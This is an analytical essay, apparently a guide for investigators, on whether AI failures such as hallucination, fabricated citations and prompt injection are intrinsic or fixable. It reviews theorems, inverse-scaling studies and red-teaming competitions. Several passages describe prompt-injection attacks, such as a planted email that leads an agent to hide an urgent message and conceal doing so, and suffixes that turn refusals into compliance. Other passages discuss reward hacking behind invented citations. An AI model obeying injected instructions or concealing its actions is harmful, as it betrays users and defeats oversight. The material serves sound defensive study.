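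This half of the argument has a gap, because a benchmark score is not a training objective. OpenAI says in its own summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument therefore depends on developers choosing data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies work that no theorem establishes.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for the effect in released models. After publishing his predictions, he put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from before and after various stages of post-training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. The effect of asking for citations was 47.8 percentage points larger in post-trained models than in base models. A simple scoring model based only on surface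 features of the citations, not on whether they existed, scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time because it contained more citations.

One would expect this if training rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, and it wasn't. The rise could also come from post-training that teaches models to do what the user asks, since a model that supplies citations on request will fabricate more of them than one that ignores the request. Naboulsi concludes that settling the matter would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) likewise lists "rewards favor answering" as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that randomise rewards and measure hallucination, useful answers and needless abstention on the same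 questions.

The evidence is therefore stronger for pretraining's contribution than for grading's. A proof and several controlled experiments support pretraining's contribution. For grading, there is a proof that guessing maximises the score, but only indirect evidence that this is why deployed models guess.

### From the objective, but not inherent

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues derive hallucination from the training objective but deny that it is "an inherent LLM deficiency". Kalai and Vempala similarly warned readers in 2023 not to take their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title says calibrated models must hallucinate. Three of the four researchers behind the *Nature* article work or worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the milder conclusion, but that conclusion does follow from the mathematics.

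The bound subtracts δ, so a model can make fewer errors than the singleton rate if its calibration is bad enough. In the argument, only pretraining keeps calibration good, and a later training stage with another objective can worsen it. Kalai and colleagues say that a well-aligned model shouldn't hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated in their sense. Such a model would say "I don't know" far more often than the people who wrote its training text.

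Miao and Kearns deliberately worsened the calibration of one small transformer by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Hallucination fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept rising slowly and hallucination stayed high, as one would expect if the ordinary training objective favours hallucination. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8% to 10%.

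In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) think the incentive account is fundamentally wrong. They argue that a language model has no internal representation of what it knows, only of which text is likely, so rewarding abstention can't teach it when to abstain. The model would produce "I don't know" as it does any other phrase, when the context resembles those in which people said it. They conclude that only an outside check on the truth of each claim can eliminate hallucination.

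The SimpleQA figures count against the stronger part of this. When GPT-5-mini went from giving best guesses to its ordinary behaviour, its wrong answers fell by 73%, from 76.7% of questions to 20.8%, while its right answers fell by only 27%, from 21.8% to 16.0%. If it had been abstaining at random, both would have fallen by about the same proportion. The model can therefore distinguish, imperfectly, the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Whether that counts as "knowledge" doesn't matter for lowering the failure rate. But 20.8% is a lot of wrong answers, and Ackermann and Emanuilov may well be right that incentives alone won't bring the rate near zero.

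Other critics doubt that people want a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. OpenAI found that a similar model declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions, and a Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) responded, "Nobody would use something that did that". SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The objection is still partly valid, because a simple mitigation that Kalai and colleagues tried on four leading models reduced right answers as well as wrong ones under ordinary grading.

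### What the marker establishes

In the birthday example, suppose S contains only changes that leave the model calibrated and its training data the same. Then F is at least about 18%. Giving up capability can't bring F below that, because the bound holds for every calibrated model, so the failure is intrinsic within this scope. If S also includes a reward for abstaining, the theorem gives no lower bound on F, and whether the failure is intrinsic becomes an open question again.

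A failure that follows from the training objective is therefore good evidence against trying to fix it with more of the same training. An investigator has a strong reason to reject a proposal to fix invented birthdays by pretraining a larger model on the same text. But the derivation gives no reason to doubt a proposal to penalise wrong answers or let the model look birthdays up, and it even helps identify what to change. Calling the failure "intrinsic" just because the objective causes it contradicts the conclusion drawn by the people who proved the theorem.

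A derivation from the training objective is evidence that a failure is intrinsic, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the failure is fixable. Nobody has derived invented citations from the singleton rate, yet commercial developers have been trying to get rid of them for years.

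## Does the failure follow from the architecture?

If a failure follows from the training objective, developers can still try changing the objective. A stronger form of the first marker is an argument that no training can remove the failure because it comes from the network's architecture. In terms of F(S, c), S then includes every possible dataset and objective, and only the architecture stays fixed. If the argument holds, an investigator can rule out retraining and consider only redesigning the system around the model or restricting its use. Researchers have made this kind of argument about both prompt injection and hallucination.

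### Nothing but the next token

The argument that prompt injection follows from the architecture rests on how a model handles its input. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that a language model doesn't separate commands from data the way a parameterised query does. It uses every token the same way, to predict the next one, so a recruiter's instructions and a sentence hidden in a CV go through the same calculation. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which parts of a prompt are data, but David C thinks these methods only add the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

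David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that nobody can fully fix it in a language model. He advises using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers shouldn't have access to privileged tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

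Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, gave much the same reason for calling the problem unsolved. Fogel works for an AI security company, which has an interest in the problem being taken seriously.

David C is right to say only that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, because his premise doesn't settle the matter. Language models have no built-in distinction between French and English either, yet they learn to tell them apart very well. When a distinction isn't built in, training has to supply it, which may still be possible.

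Telling injected text from trusted instructions is harder than telling French from English, because attackers deliberately disguise their text and hardly anyone tries to pass French off as English. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), any separation that a model learns from content alone is forgeable in principle, meaning that an attacker could write some text with a non-zero chance of passing for a trusted instruction. The paper acknowledges that a model may still separate injected text from trusted instructions in practice.

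### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the structural argument into a theorem. An embedding is the list of numbers a model first looks up for each token. In an ordinary model, instructions and data share embeddings, so "send" gets the same numbers whether it comes from the developer's system prompt or a stranger's email.

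The theorem concerns a property called semantic-faithful control. Under this property, a model's decisions about whether to refuse a request, use a tool, apply a policy or write to memory may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how it is encoded. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in plain English must also refuse it when meaningless tokens are added to the end.

The proof starts by asking how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal numbers. If half the items come from each source, the best possible method is wrong with probability

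(1 − TV) / 2

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. It is one minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible value. Suppose trusted text is 50% "please", 40% "the" and 10% "invoice", while untrusted text is 10% "please", 40% "the" and 50% "invoice". The smaller probabilities are 10%, 40% and 10%, so the overlap is 60% and TV is 0.4. The best guesser calls "please" trusted and "invoice" untrusted, tosses a coin for "the", and is wrong 30% of the time. The error is zero only when TV is 1, which means the distributions don't overlap at all.

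The proof then turns to attention, the part of the network that combines information from different positions in the text. At each step, the model computes a weighted sum over earlier positions. If the stranger's email gets any weight, it contributes to the numbers that determine what the model does. A useful model always gives the email some weight, because it couldn't summarise it otherwise.

The last step in the argument is that people can write the same request in endless ways, using paraphrases, other languages, lookalike characters or meaningless suffixes, but training can include only finitely many of them. Success on the versions in training doesn't guarantee success on the rest unless the architecture forces the model to treat them all alike. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared network can guarantee semantic-faithful control, and therefore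 that no such mechanism can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

The theorem exempts designs that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by construction:

- separate encoders for the two kinds of text, which interact only through restricted interfaces;
- attention with hard limits, so that untrusted text can't feed into the computation of control decisions;
- a policy engine outside the model, which decides whether a tool call or memory write goes ahead;
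- a permanent label for each token's source, which users can't write and the network can't erase.

### Where the proof falls short

Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 messages from chat users and found that the distributions of individual tokens overlapped by 52% to 55%, depending on how the model splits text into tokens. By their formula, someone who saw a single token without context would misjudge its source at least 26% of the time.

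But a model uses context, and its later internal states reflect whole passages. The paper assumes without proof that trusted and untrusted text overlap in those states. It argues that separating them completely would leave a model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions. That doesn't follow, because a model could record the source in one extra number and use the rest of the state for both kinds of text.

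The paper's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B don't establish the overlap either. They use maximum mean discrepancy, which, unlike TV, depends on how far apart two clouds of points are. Two clouds that lie close together without touching would have a small discrepancy even though their TV was 1.

Other experiments have looked at how models represent the source of a text. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal states whether a token belonged to the instructions or the data. In an ordinary model, the classifiers were reliable only after several layers. In ASIDE, a modified design that rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, they were right 100% of the time from the first layer. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that when text imitates a different source, current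 models represent its source more by how it sounds than by the tag that marks where it came from. This is good evidence that people can deliberately make today's models confuse sources, but it can't establish that every model of this kind must be vulnerable.

ASIDE also raises doubts about how much the theorem explains. Pant and colleagues name it as an early example of the separation they call for, so the theorem should not apply to it. Yet some injections still succeed against ASIDE models, though generally fewer than against ordinary ones. Evidently, a model can have full information about which text is data and still follow instructions in that text.

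The coverage step has a logical gap. The paper shows that success on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee success on the rest, but its main theorem is that the model *fails* on some of the rest. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums doesn't prove that it will get every sum right, but it still might. In the paper's trial, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five injection techniques, although the wording of their replies changed. Stronger evidence of failure comes from attacks that Pant and colleagues cite, in which meaningless suffixes turned refusals into compliance.

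Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every injected command, however encoded, would satisfy the property. A model that refused every request would also satisfy it, which makes it a counterexample to the theorem unless the model must also be useful. But a model that never obeyed an injected command would violate the property if a meaningless suffix moved its chance of refusing a request from 99.99% to 99.98%.

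Even a flawless proof of this kind wouldn't establish how often the model fails, since any TV below 1 gives a non-zero error. If TV were 0.999, the error floor would be (1 − 0.999)/2, or 0.05%. That is one mistake in 2,000, which many businesses would accept if the mistakes were accidents. But an attacker can send 2,000 emails, and if each had an independent 0.05% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 63%. An attacker can also choose text that lowers TV. Pant and colleagues expect a bigger budget to lower it further, but they don't prove this.

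The theorem therefore shows only that passing tests can't give a company the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query does, which David C had already concluded without a theorem. It doesn't show that prompt injection must stay common, or even that training can't make it very rare. But for a model that can move money, the lack of that guarantee is reason enough to put the safeguard outside the model.

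### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

The best-known impossibility proof for hallucination applies to every architecture. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use Georg Cantor's method of diagonalisation. They consider a table of every model's answer to every question, then define the truth so that it contradicts model 0 on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal. In this example, each true answer is the bold number above it plus one.

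| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 8 | **6** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Every model in the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. If the true answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that row, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function built to contradict the models and has no connection to facts such as birthdays or court cases. The argument also applies to any computer program, including those without a neural network. The theorem doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as databases or human control. That may be good advice, but the same reasoning would also rule out an aircraft's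 autopilot.

Mohsin and colleagues make a related argument about a real question, whether a computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a table could list the corrections, and the model and table together would do what Turing proved impossible. A model that must answer yes or no is therefore wrong in infinitely many cases. Other examples are further from ordinary use. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) suggests asking a model to write a sentence it cannot write.

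A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid these errors, but Imamura shows that it must then leave some answerable questions unanswered. In ordinary arithmetic, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one, even if it may abstain on everything else. This is a limit on capability at an error rate of zero. It doesn't apply to simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and Imamura says that the result doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

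### Can the rate still be negligible?

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) objects to the diagonal proof on several grounds. A question can have more than one right answer, and "I don't know" shouldn't simply count as an error. Real prompts also have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many, and a model with enough data could in theory learn them all. This last objection has little practical force, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens.

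The reply from Suzuki and colleagues, that errors on infinitely many inputs can still be negligible, is stronger because it doesn't depend on a maximum length. But their guarantee is no more practical. It requires training examples that are all correct and that come from the same distribution as users' questions. The proof uses a program that memorises answers, and the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion strings of ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth without some assumption about how language works. Real models need less data because language has patterns, but then we can't use the theorem to predict their error rate.

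Bowen Xu questions the assumption about the distribution. He argues that a model can in principle correct errors about facts in its training data, but when the world departs from that data, no amount of past experience guarantees that the model will generalise correctly. A second model trained to catch the errors would have to generalise too. He is right that there is no guarantee in that case, but people have the same limitation, and his argument doesn't give a failure rate either.

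### A checklist for impossibility results

An investigator who comes across a claim that some failure is mathematically unavoidable can ask five questions before relying on it.

1. Which systems does the result cover? A proof about every computer program can't help anyone choose between two of them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) has a much narrower scope. It proves that a wrapper, a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them, can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. A filter that may reject a prompt outright falls outside the result.

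2. Which failure does it concern? Compare the formal definition with the incident. If a model could satisfy the definition and still cause the same harm, the theorem is about something else.

3. Does it rule out zero failures, or does it give a rate? The company can compare a rate with what it can tolerate, as with the 18% floor in the birthday example. "Never exactly zero" matters only if a single failure would be too many.

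4. Is the result about the average case or the worst case? For accidental failures such as invented citations, the average over users' real questions usually matters more. When someone is attacking the system, the worst case matters more, because the attacker will look for it.

5. Can a component outside the model escape it? Xu and colleagues say their main theorem no longer applies once a model can use a search engine or database, because these supply information about the truth that the training examples didn't. The inseparability theorem likewise exempts a model whose tool calls need approval from separate software. In both cases the proof may rule out a repair by retraining, but it doesn't rule out a repair to the product.

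## Does the failure grow with capability?

If a failure becomes more common as models get larger and train on more text, further scaling is unlikely to remove it. Whatever makes the models more capable may also cause the failure. People often use this sign of an intrinsic failure without saying what they expect to grow.

The same failure can appear to shrink or grow with capability, depending on how it is measured. In a hypothetical example, a law firm gives a small model 1,000 questions a month. The model gets 200 wrong, 40 of them because it cites a case that doesn't exist. A larger model gets 60 of the same questions wrong, 24 of them because of invented cases. The rate of invented cases falls from 4% of answers to 2.4%, but their share of errors rises from 20% to 40%. Because the larger model is more accurate, the firm starts giving it 10,000 questions a month, and the number of invented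 cases rises from 40 a month to 240.

Only the failure rate on a fixed task is direct evidence about F(S, c). The share of errors helps developers choose what to work on next, and the amount of harm affects what rate is tolerable. A firm that could accept invented cases on 2% of questions when a lawyer checked every answer might need a rate of 0.1% once the model files documents by itself. A failure can therefore go from fixable to intrinsic without becoming more common, because the firm now uses the model for a task where the failure does more harm.

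Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company had found no critical jailbreak for the model. Anthropic still gave the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests a wider safety margin, because the model had become better at cybersecurity work and a failure could therefore do more harm.

### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

When performance on a task gets worse with scale, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. The organizers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded prizes to eleven. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the largest trained with about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest. They kept some models private so that entrants couldn't choose questions that one company's models happened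 to get wrong. They also had people answer a sample of each task, because a true-or-false quiz with the answers swapped would show inverse scaling too. People agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by what they thought was the cause.

| Proposed cause | Tasks | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | 4 | Asked to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model writes "fonder" |
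| The model imitates human mistakes | 1 | Told that John has a dog if he has a pet, and that he has no dog, the model rejects the conclusion that he has no pet |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, the model answers "dog" |
| The examples in the prompt share a misleading pattern | 2 | After examples in which every good bet won, the model approves a bad bet that happened to win |

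All eleven won third prizes. The organisers awarded no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks didn't show clearly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

### The retest

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks with the same prompts. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose again as model size increased, which they call U-shaped scaling, and on one it improved throughout.

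Wei and colleagues propose that each task contains a distractor, an easier task whose answer is wrong for the real one. In the beagle question, the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model can't handle the format, so it answers at random and is right about half the time. A medium-sized model can classify a beagle but doesn't account for the "not", so it picks "dog" and does worse than chance. A large enough model accounts for the "not" and picks "pigeon". They call this explanation speculative and did no experiment to test it.

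If they are right, a score far below chance can be a hopeful sign. A model that picks "dog" nine times in ten can read the question and knows the relevant fact, so it has less left to learn than one that guesses.

By Wei and colleagues' count, extending the downward trends to PaLM would have given the wrong prediction for seven of the eleven tasks in the retest. But an upward turn doesn't mean that the failure is going away. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 was almost always right on the question about John's pet, but did worse than every GPT-3 model when told to finish famous quotes with the wrong word. No one knows how to predict the scale at which a trend will turn, or whether it will turn again. On the pet question, accuracy rose and fell several times during the training of a single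 model.

When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the trends on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. When they had models reason step by step, even small ones answered the pet question almost perfectly. Inverse scaling with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a failure is intrinsic, because the prompt is almost always one of the things that can be changed.

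### The forecast about prompt injection

One of the four tasks that kept getting worse was a simple form of prompt injection. The prompt told the model to capitalise sentences and not to follow any instructions in them, then gave it a sentence containing a command. The right response was to copy the command with a capital letter. McKenzie and colleagues found that the smallest models couldn't do the capitalising. Medium-sized models did the task correctly, but performance fell at larger sizes as models began to obey the command. The worst results came from large models trained to be better assistants.

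Here the capability itself seems to cause the failure, since a model has to be able to follow instructions before it can follow the wrong ones. However, the failure was measured by pretraining loss rather than accuracy, and loss can rise because a model becomes more confident in answers it was already getting wrong.

McKenzie and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models would probably continue to be more susceptible to prompt injection, a case of inverse scaling, because training didn't distinguish instructions from other text. They added that developers might reduce the problem by marking the different parts of the prompt during training.

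*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 newer models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of target. The more capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but there were so many exceptions that the paper reports little consistent relationship between capability and vulnerability. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. The competition included direct attacks by users as well as instructions hidden in documents, so it wasn't purely a test of prompt injection.

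### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition limited to hidden instructions. In its 41 scenarios, an agent used tools, worked on code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an attacker who controls the text of a marketing email has to get the assistant to mark an important message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

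The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so the attackers hadn't run out of ideas when the competition ended.

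Dziemian and colleagues measured capability by the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation between capability and vulnerability was −0.31, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.3): if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still turn up about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it affect its vulnerability more than its capability does.

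Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models did better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it from the user, so these rates don't show how often the models obeyed attackers. When Haiku took the harmful action, it passed the concealment check 41.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Opus. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that Haiku took the harmful action in about 3% of attempts and Opus in about 2%. Opus was still better, but by much less than the success rates suggest. Haiku was also the only one of the three that ran with its reasoning mode on.

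Attacks often worked on more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. Of the whole set, 2.5% worked on Opus and 53% on Qwen3 VL, the lowest and highest rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model had an advantage because nobody had designed any of the attacks against it.

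The success rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which would usually be harder to find out in a real attack. The organisers also turned off the extra filters that some companies put around their models. But each attempt had to work in a single turn, so participants could see the agent's response and revise the attack, but couldn't build it up over several exchanges. A few skilled people had a large influence on the results, and the organisers ran each attempt only once, although some successful attacks failed when they repeated them on the same model. The correlation with capability is based on 13 fairly recent models, which don't cover a wide range, so a strong relationship between very weak and very strong models could be hard to see.

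The simple version of the 2023 forecast, that better models would be easier to attack, has not come true for released models. The reasoning behind it could still be right, because the forecast was about models scaled up without being taught to distinguish instructions from data, and many developers have since trained their models to resist injection. The competition couldn't separate the effect of scale from the effect of that training. But it showed that two models with similar capability can have very different failure rates, which is evidence that much of the failure in the worse model is fixable.

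### What Anthropic has reported since

Newer models seem to have continued the trend, at least at Anthropic. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions. Digital Applied (2026), quoting the system card, reports that attackers who adapt to the model succeeded against coding agents 0.41% of the time with Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% with the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also found Sonnet 5 more robust than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September 2026 system card, says that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved again in what Anthropic then called its most capable model.

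The improvement hasn't been uniform. On safety tests for coding and computer use, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and another earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and each new model came with new training as well as more capability.

A lower rate can still go with more harm. The rate fell about fivefold, from 2.09% to 0.41%. If a company responded by letting its coding agent read ten times as many files that attackers had tampered with, it would have about twice as many successful attacks.

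### Random errors and consistent errors

The share of errors can rise even as the failure rate falls, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied a case of this. They wanted to know whether more capable models fail by being consistently wrong or by being inconsistent. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

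error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

In a simple version, a right answer to a yes-or-no question scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and error is the average squared distance from 1. If the model is right 90% of the time, its average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09.

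| Chance of a right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

As the model's accuracy improves from 20% to 90%, its error falls by a factor of eight, but the random share of the error rises from 20% to 90%. The random share rises because bias falls faster than variance. Variance is also lower at the end than at the start, so the model hasn't become more erratic.

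Improvement can also reduce the share of a model's error that is random. Suppose a model answers each of nine questions correctly 90% of the time but always gets a tenth question wrong because it has learned something false. About 43% of its error is random. If a larger model always gets the nine right and still always gets the tenth wrong, its error is lower and none of it is random.

Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of errors can fall or rise as models get larger. They tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge questions, and measured each question's difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about it. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of those errors fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. In a separate experiment,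 they trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (random error), so the random share rose.

The clearest result was that, across several companies' models, errors were more random when a model reasoned longer or took more actions. This pattern held even among attempts at the same question, where short and long attempts had similar accuracy.

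From this, Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of very capable AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction is about the share of errors, so accidents need not become more common on any given task. It also depends on the training objective. They believe the objectives for their tasks were sound, but warn that consistent errors could dominate if the objective is badly specified. For example, a model that learned from user ratings to flatter people could be wrong in the same way every time.

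The split between bias and variance is useful to an investigator mainly because random errors are easy to reduce. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the table above, averaging nine answers would cut the error of the 90% model from 0.10 to 0.02, but that of the 20% model only from 0.80 to 0.66. So if rerunning a failed request usually gives a good answer, a change to the surrounding system may be enough to fix the failure. Averaging works less well for agents, because they often can't undo an action, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, and try again.

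### Comparing models fairly

*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a comparison of model sizes can go wrong. The researchers trained one model to ask questions about images that another model would get wrong, and used it on three models from the Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of valid questions each model got wrong for four of the skills tested.

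| Skill | 3 billion | 7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising signs | 57.5% | 49.2% | 49.9% |
| Recognising logos | 56.6% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching patterns | 56.4% | 51.6% | 21.2% |
| Detecting small differences | 58.2% | 44.4% | 12.2% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that scale largely resolves some failures, such as missing small differences, but that more capacity alone doesn't fix others, such as those on signs and logos. They compared models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the largest belongs to a newer generation (Qwen3-VL) than the other two (Qwen2.5-VL). On small differences, the failure rate fell by 14 percentage points from the 3-billion to the 7-billion model, and by another 32 points from the 7-billion to the 8-billion model, which is only about a seventh larger. Most of that second drop probably came from other changes between generations.

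The models answered different questions, because the questioner learns to target the weaknesses of whichever model it is testing. With a stronger questioner, the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate on reading user interfaces rose from 23.5% to 50.0%. An adaptive test like this is good at finding failures, but it can't establish whether they become rarer as models get larger.

To separate the effect of size from that of training, an investigator ideally needs at least four models, two sizes each trained in two ways. The following example uses hypothetical rates of fictitious citations on the same set of questions.

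| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12% | 5% |
| Large model | 14% | 3% |

Suppose a company replaces its small model with a larger one and changes the training at the same time, and the failure rate falls from 12% to 3%. The new training caused the drop, and it helped the larger model more. With the old training, the larger model failed more often than the small one. If the company credited the drop to scale and built an even larger model with the old training, it would probably see the failure return.

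Usually only the developer has all four models. Outsiders can use an open family that comes in several sizes with similar training, as Hägele and colleagues did with Qwen3. They should keep the questions, tools and reasoning settings the same throughout, and try more than one prompt, since a single worked example changed the trends in PaLM. Testing more than two sizes also helps, because two points can't reveal a U-shaped trend.

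If the failure rate falls steadily as the models in a family get larger, a larger model may be a reasonable fix, provided the rate gets low enough. If the rate rises, the company should look for another remedy. A rate that hardly changes with size is harder to interpret. The failure may come from something all the models in the family share, such as their training data, and the investigator has to look at models from other developers to find out.

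## Does the failure recur in independently trained models?

Models from many companies invent citations and follow injected instructions, so neither failure is likely to come from one company's mistake. When separately built models fail in the same way, the cause is probably something they share. But a shared failure isn't necessarily intrinsic to a capability, because models also have many things in common that their capabilities don't depend on.

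Most models learn from much the same public text, and nearly all are transformers. Developers compare them on the same benchmarks, which can reward the same faults, such as guessing. Some models are trained partly on the output of other companies' models and may pick up mistakes from it. Models are also given the same tasks, some of which may be ambiguous or impossible with the information supplied. A failure caused by the task itself will recur in any model given the same information. Developers can in principle change the other shared factors, although most repairs don't extend to a new architecture or a new body of training text. Three companies' models miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, for example, but the failure was avoidable.

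### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

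On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair on that leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

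Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, but on HELM the difference was only 2.2 percentage points, and accuracy had a larger effect. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both missed, compared with about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. So an investigator who checks whether a failure recurs in the best models from several companies is using the models whose wrong answers are most likely to match.

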